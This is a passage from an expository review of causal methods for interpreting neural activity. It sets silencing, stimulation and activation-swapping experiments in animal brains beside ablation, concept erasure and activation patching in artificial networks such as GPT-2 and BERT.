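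### Movements that accompany a choice

Animals usually report a choice by moving. In Britten's experiment the monkey looked towards a target, and in Meshulam's the mouse turned a wheel. A neuron that predicts the choice may therefore be related more to the movement than to the decision. The animal may also make small movements that the task does not require, such as shifting its weight or twitching its whiskers. These may begin before it answers and differ depending on the answer it is about to give.

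In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* (2019), Simon Musall and colleagues filmed mice making decisions and predicted activity across the cortex from task events and the animals' movements. Movements accounted for much more of the variation from trial to trial than the task did, especially movements that the task did not require. Some of these movements happened at consistent points in the trial, so averaging over trials did not remove the activity related to them. Neurons with similar average activity could reflect quite different combinations of movement and task.

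In *Distributed coding of choice, action and engagement across the mouse brain* (2019), Nick Steinmetz and colleagues recorded about 30,000 neurons in 42 brain regions. Neurons in nearly every region changed their activity when the mouse began to move. Far fewer regions had neurons whose activity predicted which way the mouse would turn. Comparing left turns with right turns removes the effects common to both, but the mouse may hold its body differently as it prepares for each.

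In *Not everything, not everywhere, not all at once* (2023), Ziyue Aiden Wang and colleagues related the activity of more than 50,000 neurons to movement, using methods that ranged from tracking points on the animal's body to deep neural networks trained on video. Signals related to movement were widespread but stronger in areas closer to the senses or the muscles. Movement is therefore more likely to explain a choice signal in some brain areas than in others.

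Researchers often try to remove the effect of movement by predicting each neuron's activity from video and checking whether adding the choice improves the prediction. If it does, the neuron carries some information about the choice that the measured movements do not account for, though video does not show every tensed muscle. If adding the choice does not improve the prediction, the neuron may still be part of the decision. Suppose a neuron helps the mouse decide to turn left, and the decision makes the mouse lean left before it turns the wheel. The lean then contains much of the same information as the neuron, so subtracting everything the lean predicts also removes the neuron's contribution to the choice.

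Experimenters can separate a decision from the direction of a movement by not showing the animal in advance which movement will report its answer. A monkey might judge the motion of some dots and only afterwards see a red target and a green one, in positions that vary from trial to trial. Looking at the red target always means "left". If a neuron's activity predicts a "left" answer before the targets appear, that activity cannot be a plan for a particular eye movement. The neuron could still share noise with the neurons that the monkey's brain uses to decide, or receive the decision from them.

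## Evidence from silencing and removing activity

A researcher can test whether a system needs some activity by removing it and seeing what the system still does. Neuroscientists destroy tissue, cool it, switch neurons off with light, or inject a drug such as muscimol, which silences nearby neurons for hours. AI researchers set the activations of chosen units to zero or another fixed value, which they call ablation. Unlike a choice probability, an effect of silencing can't arise merely because the neurons share noise with others or receive signals from a decision already made.

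Silencing can still mislead, because it may leave behaviour unchanged even though the system normally uses the activity, or change behaviour a great deal even though the activity does not do what the researcher thinks. Two new versions of the agent that eats red objects illustrate this. In the first, a unit C also switches on for red objects, and the agent eats if either A or C is on. In the second, a unit D is always on, and the agent eats only if both A and D are on. Each agent meets the same 100 objects and gets a point for each red object it eats and each non-red object it leaves.

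| Agent | Score when intact | A silenced | Other unit silenced | Both silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats if A or C is on | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Eats if A and D are on | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A researcher who silenced one unit at a time in the first agent would conclude that neither unit matters. In the second agent, D seems exactly as important as A, although D is in the same state for every object and so carries no information about colour.

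### The dispute over area LIP

Many neurons in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, each respond to a particular place the monkey might look at. When the monkey judges which way something is moving and answers by looking at a target in that place, these neurons fire faster as evidence for that answer builds up, and their firing rises more steeply when the motion is stronger. Many neuroscientists interpreted this rise as a running total of the evidence.

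Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether the decision depends on this activity. Two monkeys watched a patch of drifting stripes for about a second and then looked at one of two targets. The average choice probability was 0.70 in LIP, compared with 0.54 in the motion area MT. If a stronger relationship with choices meant a larger contribution to them, silencing LIP should have done more harm. Katz and colleagues injected muscimol where they had found the most typical neurons, and used electrodes beside the injection to confirm that the neurons had stopped responding. They then fitted the monkeys' choices with the curve

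*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*x* − α)))

where *P* is the probability of choosing one of the targets and *x* is the strength of motion towards it. The slope β measures the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and α measures its bias towards one answer.

In six sessions with MT silenced, sensitivity fell by 68.5%. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it fell by 3.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and there was no measurable bias. If an unbiased monkey normally judged a certain motion correctly 90% of the time, losses of this size would lower its accuracy to about 67% with MT silenced and 89% with LIP silenced.

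The drug did affect behaviour in another task. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas were compensating. Accuracy showed no trend within or across sessions, and performance did not drop in six further sessions with both targets on the affected side, where the other hemisphere should have been less able to compensate.

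In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP. They mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys, found them spread over 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back, and silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three received muscimol, and the fourth received a drug that acts on receptors a virus had introduced into its LIP neurons.

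In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced side less often. In sessions with a clear early bias, they were initially right about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80% to 100% of the time when the other one was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by the 500th, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the early bias also weakened from one session to the next.

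Selecting sessions for a large early bias makes some later decline likely by chance. But the decline within sessions was statistically strong in three of the monkeys, and the decline across sessions does not depend on that selection. The larger injections create another uncertainty, because silencing a whole area increases the risk of also silencing its neighbours, which can inflate the effect (*What can we learn from inactivation studies?*).

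Fading alone does not explain why the two experiments disagree. Katz and colleagues found no early dip when they calculated accuracy over every 40 consecutive trials. In 13 sessions, they had also tested the monkeys while the drug was going in. Jeurissen and colleagues therefore suggest that the smaller injections had a weaker effect and that LIP neurons that were still active quickly compensated for it. They also suggest the conspicuous stripes gave the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time. Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the standard moving dots, but they tested these in only two sessions.

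Neither group found a consistent loss of sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues argue that silencing LIP on one side should produce a bias, because LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for and against both answers. This is reasonable, but a bias would also appear if LIP only made places on one side more attractive to look at, which would fit the free-choice results. The monkeys' initial bias makes it hard to argue that LIP has no influence on these decisions, but researchers still dispute whether it influences them by accumulating evidence.

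A more recent paper, *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, describes recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons in monkeys that used one eye movement to report when they had decided and another to report what they had decided. These recordings can separate signals about the timing of a decision from signals about its content, but they cannot show whether the decision depends on either signal.

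Silencing can also help interpret choice probabilities. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares how well slow voltage changes in MT and in V4, another visual area, predicted choices before and after researchers silenced the neurons there. A signal that still predicts the choice after silencing cannot depend on the firing of those neurons.

### Redundant brain areas

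Some brain areas can compensate for each other so well that silencing either one reveals little. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, monkeys that lose one of these areas have only temporary trouble with eye movements, but the trouble lasts if they lose both. The first agent in the table has the same kind of redundancy.

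In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016), the redundancy was between the two hemispheres of the brain. Mice learned which movement to make and then had to wait before making it. While they waited, activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicted the coming movement. Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side with light, and the activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement once the light went off. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the wait. They also cut the fibres that connect the hemispheres and found that each side could maintain the activity by itself.

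Either side of this cortex can hold the plan, and each can restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone might have suggested that this cortex is unnecessary for holding a plan, and silencing both might have suggested that the plan depends on a single circuit spanning the two hemispheres. Hu and colleagues use the experiment to show how a combination of perturbations can reveal an organisation that no single perturbation would. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that the activity also came back after a disruption of the cerebellum on both sides, and suggests that other parts of the cortex or the basal ganglia might supply the missing information.

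*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an experiment by Wilke and colleagues in which monkeys with LIP silenced on one side tended to avoid one target but sometimes still chose it. On the trials when they chose it, brain scans showed increased activity in several frontal, parietal and temporal areas of both hemispheres. These areas may have compensated for the loss of LIP, but the evidence is again a correlation between activity and choice. Researchers would have to silence these areas as well to test whether they compensated.

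### Side effects of sudden silencing

Silencing one brain area can also disrupt a second area that could do its job without the first. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied this in rats and zebra finches in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart, which earlier experiments had shown rats could still do after losing their motor cortex. Yet when they silenced the motor cortex of trained rats with muscimol, the rats' paw movements and timing deteriorated badly. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the operation that rat performed as well as it had before the injection.

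Male zebra finches learn a courtship song. A small brain region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which controls the song's timing. After Otchy and colleagues injected a drug to silence Nif on both sides, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. Injections slightly above Nif had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC. When Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif, the birds did not sing for two days and then produced much the same songs as before.

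To find out what happened in the meantime, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC's resting activity dropped sharply and recovered over several hours. Its activity during song was abnormal at first but regained its old pattern over the next few days, mostly overnight. HVC activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

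Otchy and colleagues used a simulation to suggest why HVC recovers. They modelled it as a chain of neurons in which each link triggers the next, with some added input from Nif. Without that input, activity often died out before the end of the chain. If the neurons then gradually became easier to excite, as real neurons often do when their input falls, activity reached the end again. The model also predicted that songs would at first be slower and break off early more often, which is what happened in the birds. Otchy and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could be involved.

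Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour currently needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. Unit D is permissive. If D were permanently lost and the agent's eating mechanism adjusted so that A's signal was enough, the agent would score 100 again. Nif appears to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, though Otchy and colleagues think it may be instructive when young birds learn a song.

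An effect that disappears is therefore ambiguous. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that recovery after a lesion could mean that the area was never directly involved or that another area took over its function. The finches that had lost Nif on both sides did not sing while they recovered, so they could not have relearned their songs through practice. Practice probably did matter for Jeurissen's monkeys. Their bias shrank as they worked and was smaller in later sessions, even though the drug wore off and they rested for at least three days between sessions. But they may only have learned to correct a bias that was losing them rewards, without any other area taking over the accumulation of evidence.

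Silencing some neurons can also activate others. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues silenced hippocampal neurons that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. This made other, previously quiet neurons active, and the animals later lost their preference for the place. A researcher who measured only behaviour might have concluded that the preference disappeared simply because the silenced cells had stored it, and missed the role of the newly active ones.

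### Selective units in artificial networks

Artificial networks avoid some of these problems. An AI researcher can silence exactly the intended units, and the weights stay fixed, so the network can't relearn. But the researcher has to replace the missing activity with some value, and the later layers may never have received zero in training. Suppose the second agent eats when the signals from A and D add up to 2. Setting D to zero stops it from eating, but setting D to its average changes nothing, because D is always at 1. Setting A to its average of 0.5 still stops the agent from eating. Replacing activity with its average can therefore distinguish a unit that carries information from one that only has to be on, but neuroscientists have no easy way to hold neurons at their average activity.

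Ari Morcos and colleagues examined whether the most selective units are also the most important in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They studied networks that sort images into classes and defined a unit's selectivity as

(*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest)

where *μ*_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and *μ*_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0. When Morcos and colleagues removed units and measured the loss of accuracy, selectivity was a poor guide to how much a unit mattered.

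Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure, though. If a network sorts images evenly divided among 1,000 classes, misclassifying every image in one class lowers its overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how removing it affects overall accuracy. However, removing a single unit could sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity helped to predict that loss. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training. In one network, they reduced it by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy. A network may therefore use its selective units for particular classes even though it could have learned the task with much less selective ones.

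Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, choose which units to remove by how they affect the output. In its simplest form, a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by how much the output changes when that activation changes slightly. A very active unit can have a negative contribution because it counts against the network's answer. A channel is a set of units that detect the same feature in different parts of an image, and Melander and colleagues looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. In the image classifier ResNet-50, removing the 2% of channels that contributed most to identifying black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy for that class and barely affected others. Across classes, they had to remove fewer channels when selecting by contribution instead of activation.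 Selecting by contribution is a good way to find the units that an answer depends on, but it does not identify what those units represent.

The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love looked for similar units in networks trained only to recognise objects. They gave the networks views from many positions in a virtual room and found units that resembled place cells. Networks with random weights had them too. A decoder could recover the viewer's location from the activations, even after Luo and colleagues excluded the units that looked most like place cells. They conclude that such cell types are superfluous to spatial cognition.

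However, excluding units from a decoder is different from silencing them inside a system. The experiment shows that location can be decoded without the place-like units, but it cannot show whether navigation depends on them, because an object classifier does not navigate. Real place cells might still matter to an animal if the areas that guide its movements receive input from those cells and not the others.

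### Erasing a decoded property

Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a way to remove a property instead of a unit in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They train a linear decoder to find the property in a language model's activations. If *w* is the decoder's list of weights, they replace each list of activations *x* with

*x* − [(*w·x*) / (*w·w*)] *w*

which removes everything that this decoder could use. They then train another decoder on what remains and repeat the process until no linear decoder does better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they let the model continue from the altered activations and measure how much worse it does its ordinary task. Because erasing anything might do harm, they compare the result with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions.

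The language model BERT had to predict the words in a sentence. When the words were visible in the input, it was right about 94% of the time. Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced this to about 62%, whereas erasing the same number of random directions reduced it only to about 90%. Decoders identified where phrases began with about 85% accuracy, but erasing that information had no noticeable effect on BERT's predictions. Decoding accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much BERT depended on a property.

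A loss of performance does not prove that the model used the erased property. In the original set of 100 objects, erasing everything that a linear decoder could use to predict roundness from unit A would leave A constant, and the agent could no longer tell red objects from others. This would seem to show that the agent uses shape. Abhinav Kumar and colleagues analyse this kind of failure, in which removing one property also damages others that correlate with it, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). Performance can also survive the erasure of a property that the model does use, because the model may use information that no linear decoder can detect.

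In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, which removes all linearly decodable information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. Alicja Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) that LEACE and mean projection were both more precise than the original procedure. Greater precision reduces unnecessary damage, but it still can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data.

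### Later layers that compensate

Language models can partly compensate for ablation even though their weights do not change. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the small language model GPT-2 continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that copy the right name to the end. When they disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads in later layers began copying it.

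Researchers measure such compensation by comparing a component's direct effect on the output with the total effect of removing it. If a head directly adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and later layers add 2 extra points once it is removed, the score falls by only 1. An ordinary ablation would then make the head seem a third as important as it normally is.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues found this compensation in a larger model and called it the hydra effect (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that it occurs in several families of models but is incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. Part of it comes from a step that rescales the activations just before the output. Removing a head can cause this step to amplify what the other components contribute, which sometimes made up for as much as 30%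 of the head's direct effect. In other cases, neurons that normally counteract the head's output stop doing so. Neither mechanism performs the missing head's function, so a small ablation effect does not establish that the model has a backup.

### From causal relevance to causal role

Removing a component from a brain or a microprocessor can show that the component is causally relevant, but not what its causal role is. Hu and colleagues recommend that, to identify the role, researchers first state what operation they think the component performs, then predict where and when removing it will have an effect and which later quantities will or will not change.

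When Katz and colleagues moved the stripes outside the part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons covered, the monkeys' performance returned to normal. This is some evidence that MT does more than keep the monkeys alert, because moving the stripes should not have helped if that were its only role. A further test would be whether the monkeys could still judge colour in the affected part, which they should if the silenced neurons represent motion.

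*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* gives a more exact example. If evidence accumulates at a steady rate *v* and the decision ends when the total reaches a threshold *B*, it takes time *B*/*v*. Raising the threshold by *k* adds *k*/*v*, so it delays decisions most when the evidence is weak. If the superior colliculus ends the decision, silencing it might act like a higher threshold. With the weakest motion, silencing it delayed the monkeys' decisions about five times as much as it delayed simple eye movements. The monkeys also became more sensitive to motion, as would be expected if they waited for more evidence. Slower eye movements would not explain either result. Silencing LIP on one side produced neither sign of a higher threshold.

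The evidence from the superior colliculus is mixed. Jun and colleagues silenced it and saw no signs of a higher threshold. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* suggests that the monkeys in that experiment may not have been using a threshold. The superior colliculus and LIP also send signals to each other, so part of the effect of silencing the colliculus might have come through LIP.

Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, used a detailed model of decisions to interpret the errors of rats that had to accumulate evidence from sounds. Silencing a frontal area caused large impairments. According to the model, this disrupted the path from the accumulated evidence to the response, not the accumulation itself. Silencing the parietal cortex had little effect, although neurons in both areas seem to track the evidence.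 In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, mice compared the number of towers they had seen on their left and right. Silencing different parts of the cortex changed how much the mice relied on evidence from different periods before the silencing. Results like these could contradict a theory about how long an area holds evidence, but not a theory that says only that the area is "involved in decisions".

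Testing what activity stands for requires a prediction that would differ if it stood for something else. Silencing A makes the agent miss the same meals whether A stands for red or round. The predictions would differ if the agent also used A to sort objects into boxes, by colour on some days and by shape on others. Removing A should then disrupt only sorting by colour if A stands for red, and only sorting by shape if it stands for round. Even this result would not show whether switching A on when the agent is in front of a white object would make the agent eat it.

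## Evidence from stimulating and swapping activity

If unit A marks objects as red and the agent uses that mark to decide what to eat, switching A on in front of a white object should make the agent eat it. This is a harder test for a theory of decoding than silencing A. Silencing can show only that behaviour changes, usually for the worse, which can happen for many reasons. Predicting the effect of switching A on at the wrong moment requires a theory of which behaviour A's content leads to.

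Switching units on also helps with the two agents for which silencing was misleading. Silencing A did not affect the agent that eats if either A or C is on, but switching A on in front of a white object makes it eat, so it responds to A. The agent that needs both A and D also eats the white object if A is switched on, but switching D on changes nothing, because D is always on. The researcher can therefore distinguish the unit that selects the food from the unit that only has to be on.

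Switching A on does not show whether A stands for red or round, because the agent should eat in either case. It also does not show that A normally starts the eating, because a unit that is never active in ordinary circumstances might have the same effect if a researcher forced it on.

### Changing the direction that a monkey reports

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (1990), Newsome, Britten and colleagues reported damaging small parts of the motion area MT in monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. A day later, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together as before to judge their direction. The researchers pointed out that this did not establish what MT contributes, because MT might only supply a general drive to another area that contains the direction signals.

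Newsome and colleagues therefore tried to add a signal. MT neurons that prefer the same direction sit together in columns, so a weak current can activate a group of them. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed 10 microamperes through an electrode in MT while the dots were moving. If the neurons near the electrode preferred upward motion, and the monkey's brain used their activity as a sign of upward motion, the monkey should have answered "up" more often.

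They stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys and found a statistically significant effect at 30. At 29 of those 30, the monkey's answers shifted towards the neurons' preferred direction. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, at least 29 of the 30 would go towards the preferred direction about once in 35 million attempts.

Researchers can express the size of the shift in dots by adding a term *s* for the current to the curve that Katz and colleagues fitted to their monkeys' choices:

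*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*x* + *s* − α)))

Here *x* is the percentage of dots moving together in the neurons' preferred direction, with negative values for the opposite direction, and β and α are again the monkey's sensitivity and bias. In one experiment *s* was 7.7, and in another 20.1. With *s* at 7.7, a monkey that saw 5% of the dots moving in the opposite direction would answer as if 2.7% were moving in the preferred direction.

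The direction of the shift depended on the site, so a general drive cannot explain these results. At two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, the current pushed the monkey's answers in opposite directions. When Newsome and colleagues stimulated neurons that responded to a part of the visual field away from the dots, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that the current triggered an eye movement towards one of the targets, because the position of the dots should not have mattered if it had.

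The effect also depends on the current being weak. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of stimulation experiments, reports that 80 microamperes removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. A current that strong probably activates columns with many different preferences, which in effect adds noise.

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready. Stimulation sped up decisions in favour of the preferred direction and slowed decisions in favour of the opposite direction, as one would expect if it added evidence for the preferred direction. Suppose a decision requires 2 units of evidence and the dots supply 4 units a second, so the monkey decides in 0.5 seconds. If stimulation adds 1 unit a second for the preferred direction, the decision takes 0.4 seconds when the dots move in that direction and about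 0.67 seconds when they move in the opposite direction.

Stimulating the parietal area LIP also influences which direction monkeys report and how long they take, although Katz and colleagues found that silencing it barely affected the monkeys' sensitivity to motion. These findings are compatible because later areas may respond to LIP when it is unusually active even if they don't need its input for the task.

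### What the monkeys could not report

The monkeys in these experiments could respond only by looking at one of two targets, so they could not have reported a flash of light, or a feeling that something was coming closer, if the current had produced one. This matters because, according to *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, most MT neurons respond to binocular disparity as well as direction. Disparity is the small difference between the two eyes' images that helps animals see depth. Activity at one site might therefore stand for "upward", "near" or "something near moving upward", and a monkey that could choose only "up" or "down" would answer "up" in the first and third cases.

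Researchers can narrow down what a site's activity means by changing the task the animal performs. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes a site in MSTd, an area that responds to an animal's own movement, where neurons preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward motion. Stimulating the site biased the monkey towards answering "clockwise" when it judged rotation and "rightward" when it judged sideways motion. A researcher who had used only one of these tasks would probably have missed part of what the activity means.

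Other experiments show that stimulating neurons tuned to a feature does not always change judgements about that feature. Cicmil and Krug describe one in which stimulating MT biased monkeys' judgements of large differences in depth but not of fine ones, although some MT neurons were sensitive enough to account for the fine judgements. In another, stimulating MSTd changed monkeys' judgements of the direction they were moving when they relied on sight, but not when they relied on their sense of balance. The neurons carried information about balance, though only weakly at the sites in that experiment.

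Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brains of patients with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. When researchers stimulated a region that responds to colour in one such patient, the patient reported a "blue, purple colour". Later recordings from the same electrode showed that the site responded most strongly to blue-purple. The patient could have reported anything, so this match is better evidence about content than a shift in choices between two options would be. Such a match is unusual. In one study, stimulating regions that respond to faces often evoked hallucinations of faces or stopped patients from naming familiar people. In another, stimulating a face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light.

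### Stimulating cells that respond to a place

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested whether place cells guide a mouse's behaviour. Each mouse ran on a wheel, with its head held still, through a virtual corridor two metres long. To get sugar water, it had to stop for three seconds in a zone between 160 and 179 centimetres from the start and lick at least three times. The trial ended if the mouse licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the far wall.

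Robinson and colleagues recorded about 600 hippocampal neurons in each session, of which about 140 had a preferred place in the corridor. They then used light to activate one group of cells for about a second whenever the mouse passed the 105-centimetre mark. Depending on the session, these were cells that normally fire in the reward zone, cells that normally fire near the start, or cells with no preferred place.

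If activity in the reward-zone cells represents being in the reward zone, stimulating them halfway along the track should make the mouse lick too early. Stimulating the start-zone cells should make it behave as if it still had a long way to go, if their activity represents being near the start. Both predictions were right. Mice licked more at the point of stimulation when the reward-zone cells were stimulated. The increase was larger when more of the targeted cells responded, though on average only about 15 did in a session. Stimulating the start-zone cells did not increase licking, but mice ran past the reward zone more often than when the reward-zone cells were stimulated. Stimulating neurons without a preferred place produced neither effect, although more of them responded to the light.

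The overshooting is stronger evidence than the licking, because stimulation might directly trigger the licking movement, whereas the mice overshot some time after the light had gone off. The start-zone cells also do not seem to mean simply "run", since the mice's average speed did not change measurably during stimulation. They could still stand for distance travelled or time elapsed since the trial began, rather than for a place.

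We can be less certain what the reward-zone cells represent. The mouse always found sugar water in the same place and always licked there, so we would expect stimulation to cause early licking whether the cells stood for the place, the reward or the act of licking. Robinson and colleagues accept that some of the stimulated cells may have encoded reward, but estimate from earlier work that an average session included only one or two such cells. A stronger test would be to move the reward and let the mouse learn its new position. If some cells still fired at the old position and stood for that place, stimulating them should no longer make the mouse lick.

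The stimulation also changed how the mice behaved. They slowed down more than usual around the point of stimulation, and over successive trials they began slowing before they reached it, as if they had learned to expect something there. Many place cells had also shifted their preferred places by the end of the session. Some of what Robinson and colleagues measured may therefore reflect what the mice learned from the stimulation rather than what the cells represented at the start.

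### Swapping activity between inputs

An electrode or a flash of light imposes a pattern of activity that the brain may never produce by itself. AI researchers can avoid part of this problem by inserting activity that the network produced on another input, a method called an interchange intervention or activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher gives a language model the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component. The researcher then gives the model "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

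A swap can also test a theory about the steps of a computation. Geiger and colleagues use a circuit with four binary inputs. Variable B1 is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 otherwise, and B2 is defined the same way for the last two. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2. Psychologists give children and chimpanzees a task of this form, in which they judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as each pair containing two identical objects.

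| | Inputs | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second input | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First input with B1 from the second | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the circuit works as described, swapping B1 must change C to 1. The circuit normally outputs 0 for both inputs, so the 1 cannot be a copy of either normal output. To predict the 1, the theory has to be right about how B1 combines with B2.

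A rival circuit calculates C directly from all four inputs. It also has a unit that is 1 whenever the first two inputs match, but that unit sends its output nowhere. The two circuits give the same output for all 16 possible inputs, and an observer can decode with perfect accuracy whether the first two inputs match from either circuit's activity. After the swap in the table, however, the rival's output stays at 0.

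Researchers summarise such tests by interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the output after a swap matches the prediction of the proposed algorithm. In 128 of the 256 possible pairs of first and second inputs, B1 has the same value for both, so the theory predicts no change. In the other 128, it predicts that C will flip. The matching circuit scores 100%. The rival's output never changes, so it matches the prediction in the first 128 cases and scores 50%. Because a unit that has no effect on the output can score well above zero, researchers should report separately the cases in which the theory predicts a change.

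Setting B1 to zero would also show that the rival explanation is wrong here, because zero is one of the unit's two normal values, so silencing it is a kind of swap. In a trained network, swapping is safer than zeroing because it uses a value that the unit has taken on another input. The researcher must also decide before the comparison which unit counts as B1, because even the rival explanation would pass the test if the researcher could redefine the variables without limit.

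Swapping activity gives evidence about the system in which the swap is made. Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, used recordings from one person who spoke, mimed and imagined the same 100 sentences. They trained artificial networks to reconstruct speech from the recordings, then replaced some of a network's activity for a mimed sentence with its activity for the spoken one. Replacing the activity of any one unit made almost no difference, but replacing that of a small group improved the reconstruction. This shows which units the artificial decoder relies on, but it does not show that the person's brain shares activity between speaking and miming in the same way.

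### Learning which direction to swap

In the circuit, B1 has its own unit, but trained networks usually spread several variables over the same units. Suppose one unit carries B1 + B2 and another carries B1 − B2. The two units have the values (1, 1) for the first input in the table and (1, −1) for the second. Swapping the first unit changes nothing, because its value is the same for both inputs. Swapping the second unit gives (1, −1), which changes B1 and B2 together and leaves C at 0. A researcher who swapped one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable B1.

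The solution is to swap along a direction that combines the units. If *x* is the activity on the first input, *x*′ is the activity on the second and *v* is a direction of length 1, the new activity is

*x* + (*v·x*′ − *v·x*)*v*

This replaces the part of *x* that lies along *v* and keeps the rest. When *v* points equally along both units, the new activity is (0, 0). The network produces the same activity when B1 and B2 are both 0, so C becomes 1, as the theory predicts.

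Researchers do not know the right direction in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and co-authors, proposed a way to learn it called distributed alignment search. The search starts with a random direction, swaps activity along it for many pairs of inputs, and compares the network's outputs with those the proposed algorithm predicts. It then adjusts the direction to reduce the errors and repeats, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The researcher then tests the learned direction on new pairs. For a theory with several variables, the search learns several directions at right angles to each other.

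In networks trained to compare two pairs of objects, the researchers could not find groups of individual units that played the roles of B1 and B2. After rotating the activity so that each variable had its own directions, they found the structure of the matching circuit. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues extended the method to the language model Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They found that when Alpaca judged whether a price lay between two limits, some of its activity played the roles of two variables, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit.

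Distributed alignment search learns to control a network's output, so it tests whether the network uses a variable better than an ordinary decoder, which only learns to predict the variable. For the same reason, the search may produce the predicted output through a mechanism that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues warn that a powerful search can find a variable that exists only for the narrow set of inputs in the experiment. They also cite work from 2025 in which variables found through linear directions helped to predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the same question about prices in another currency. Directions that worked only by accident would be unlikely to help with such predictions.

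### Swaps that wake a dormant pathway

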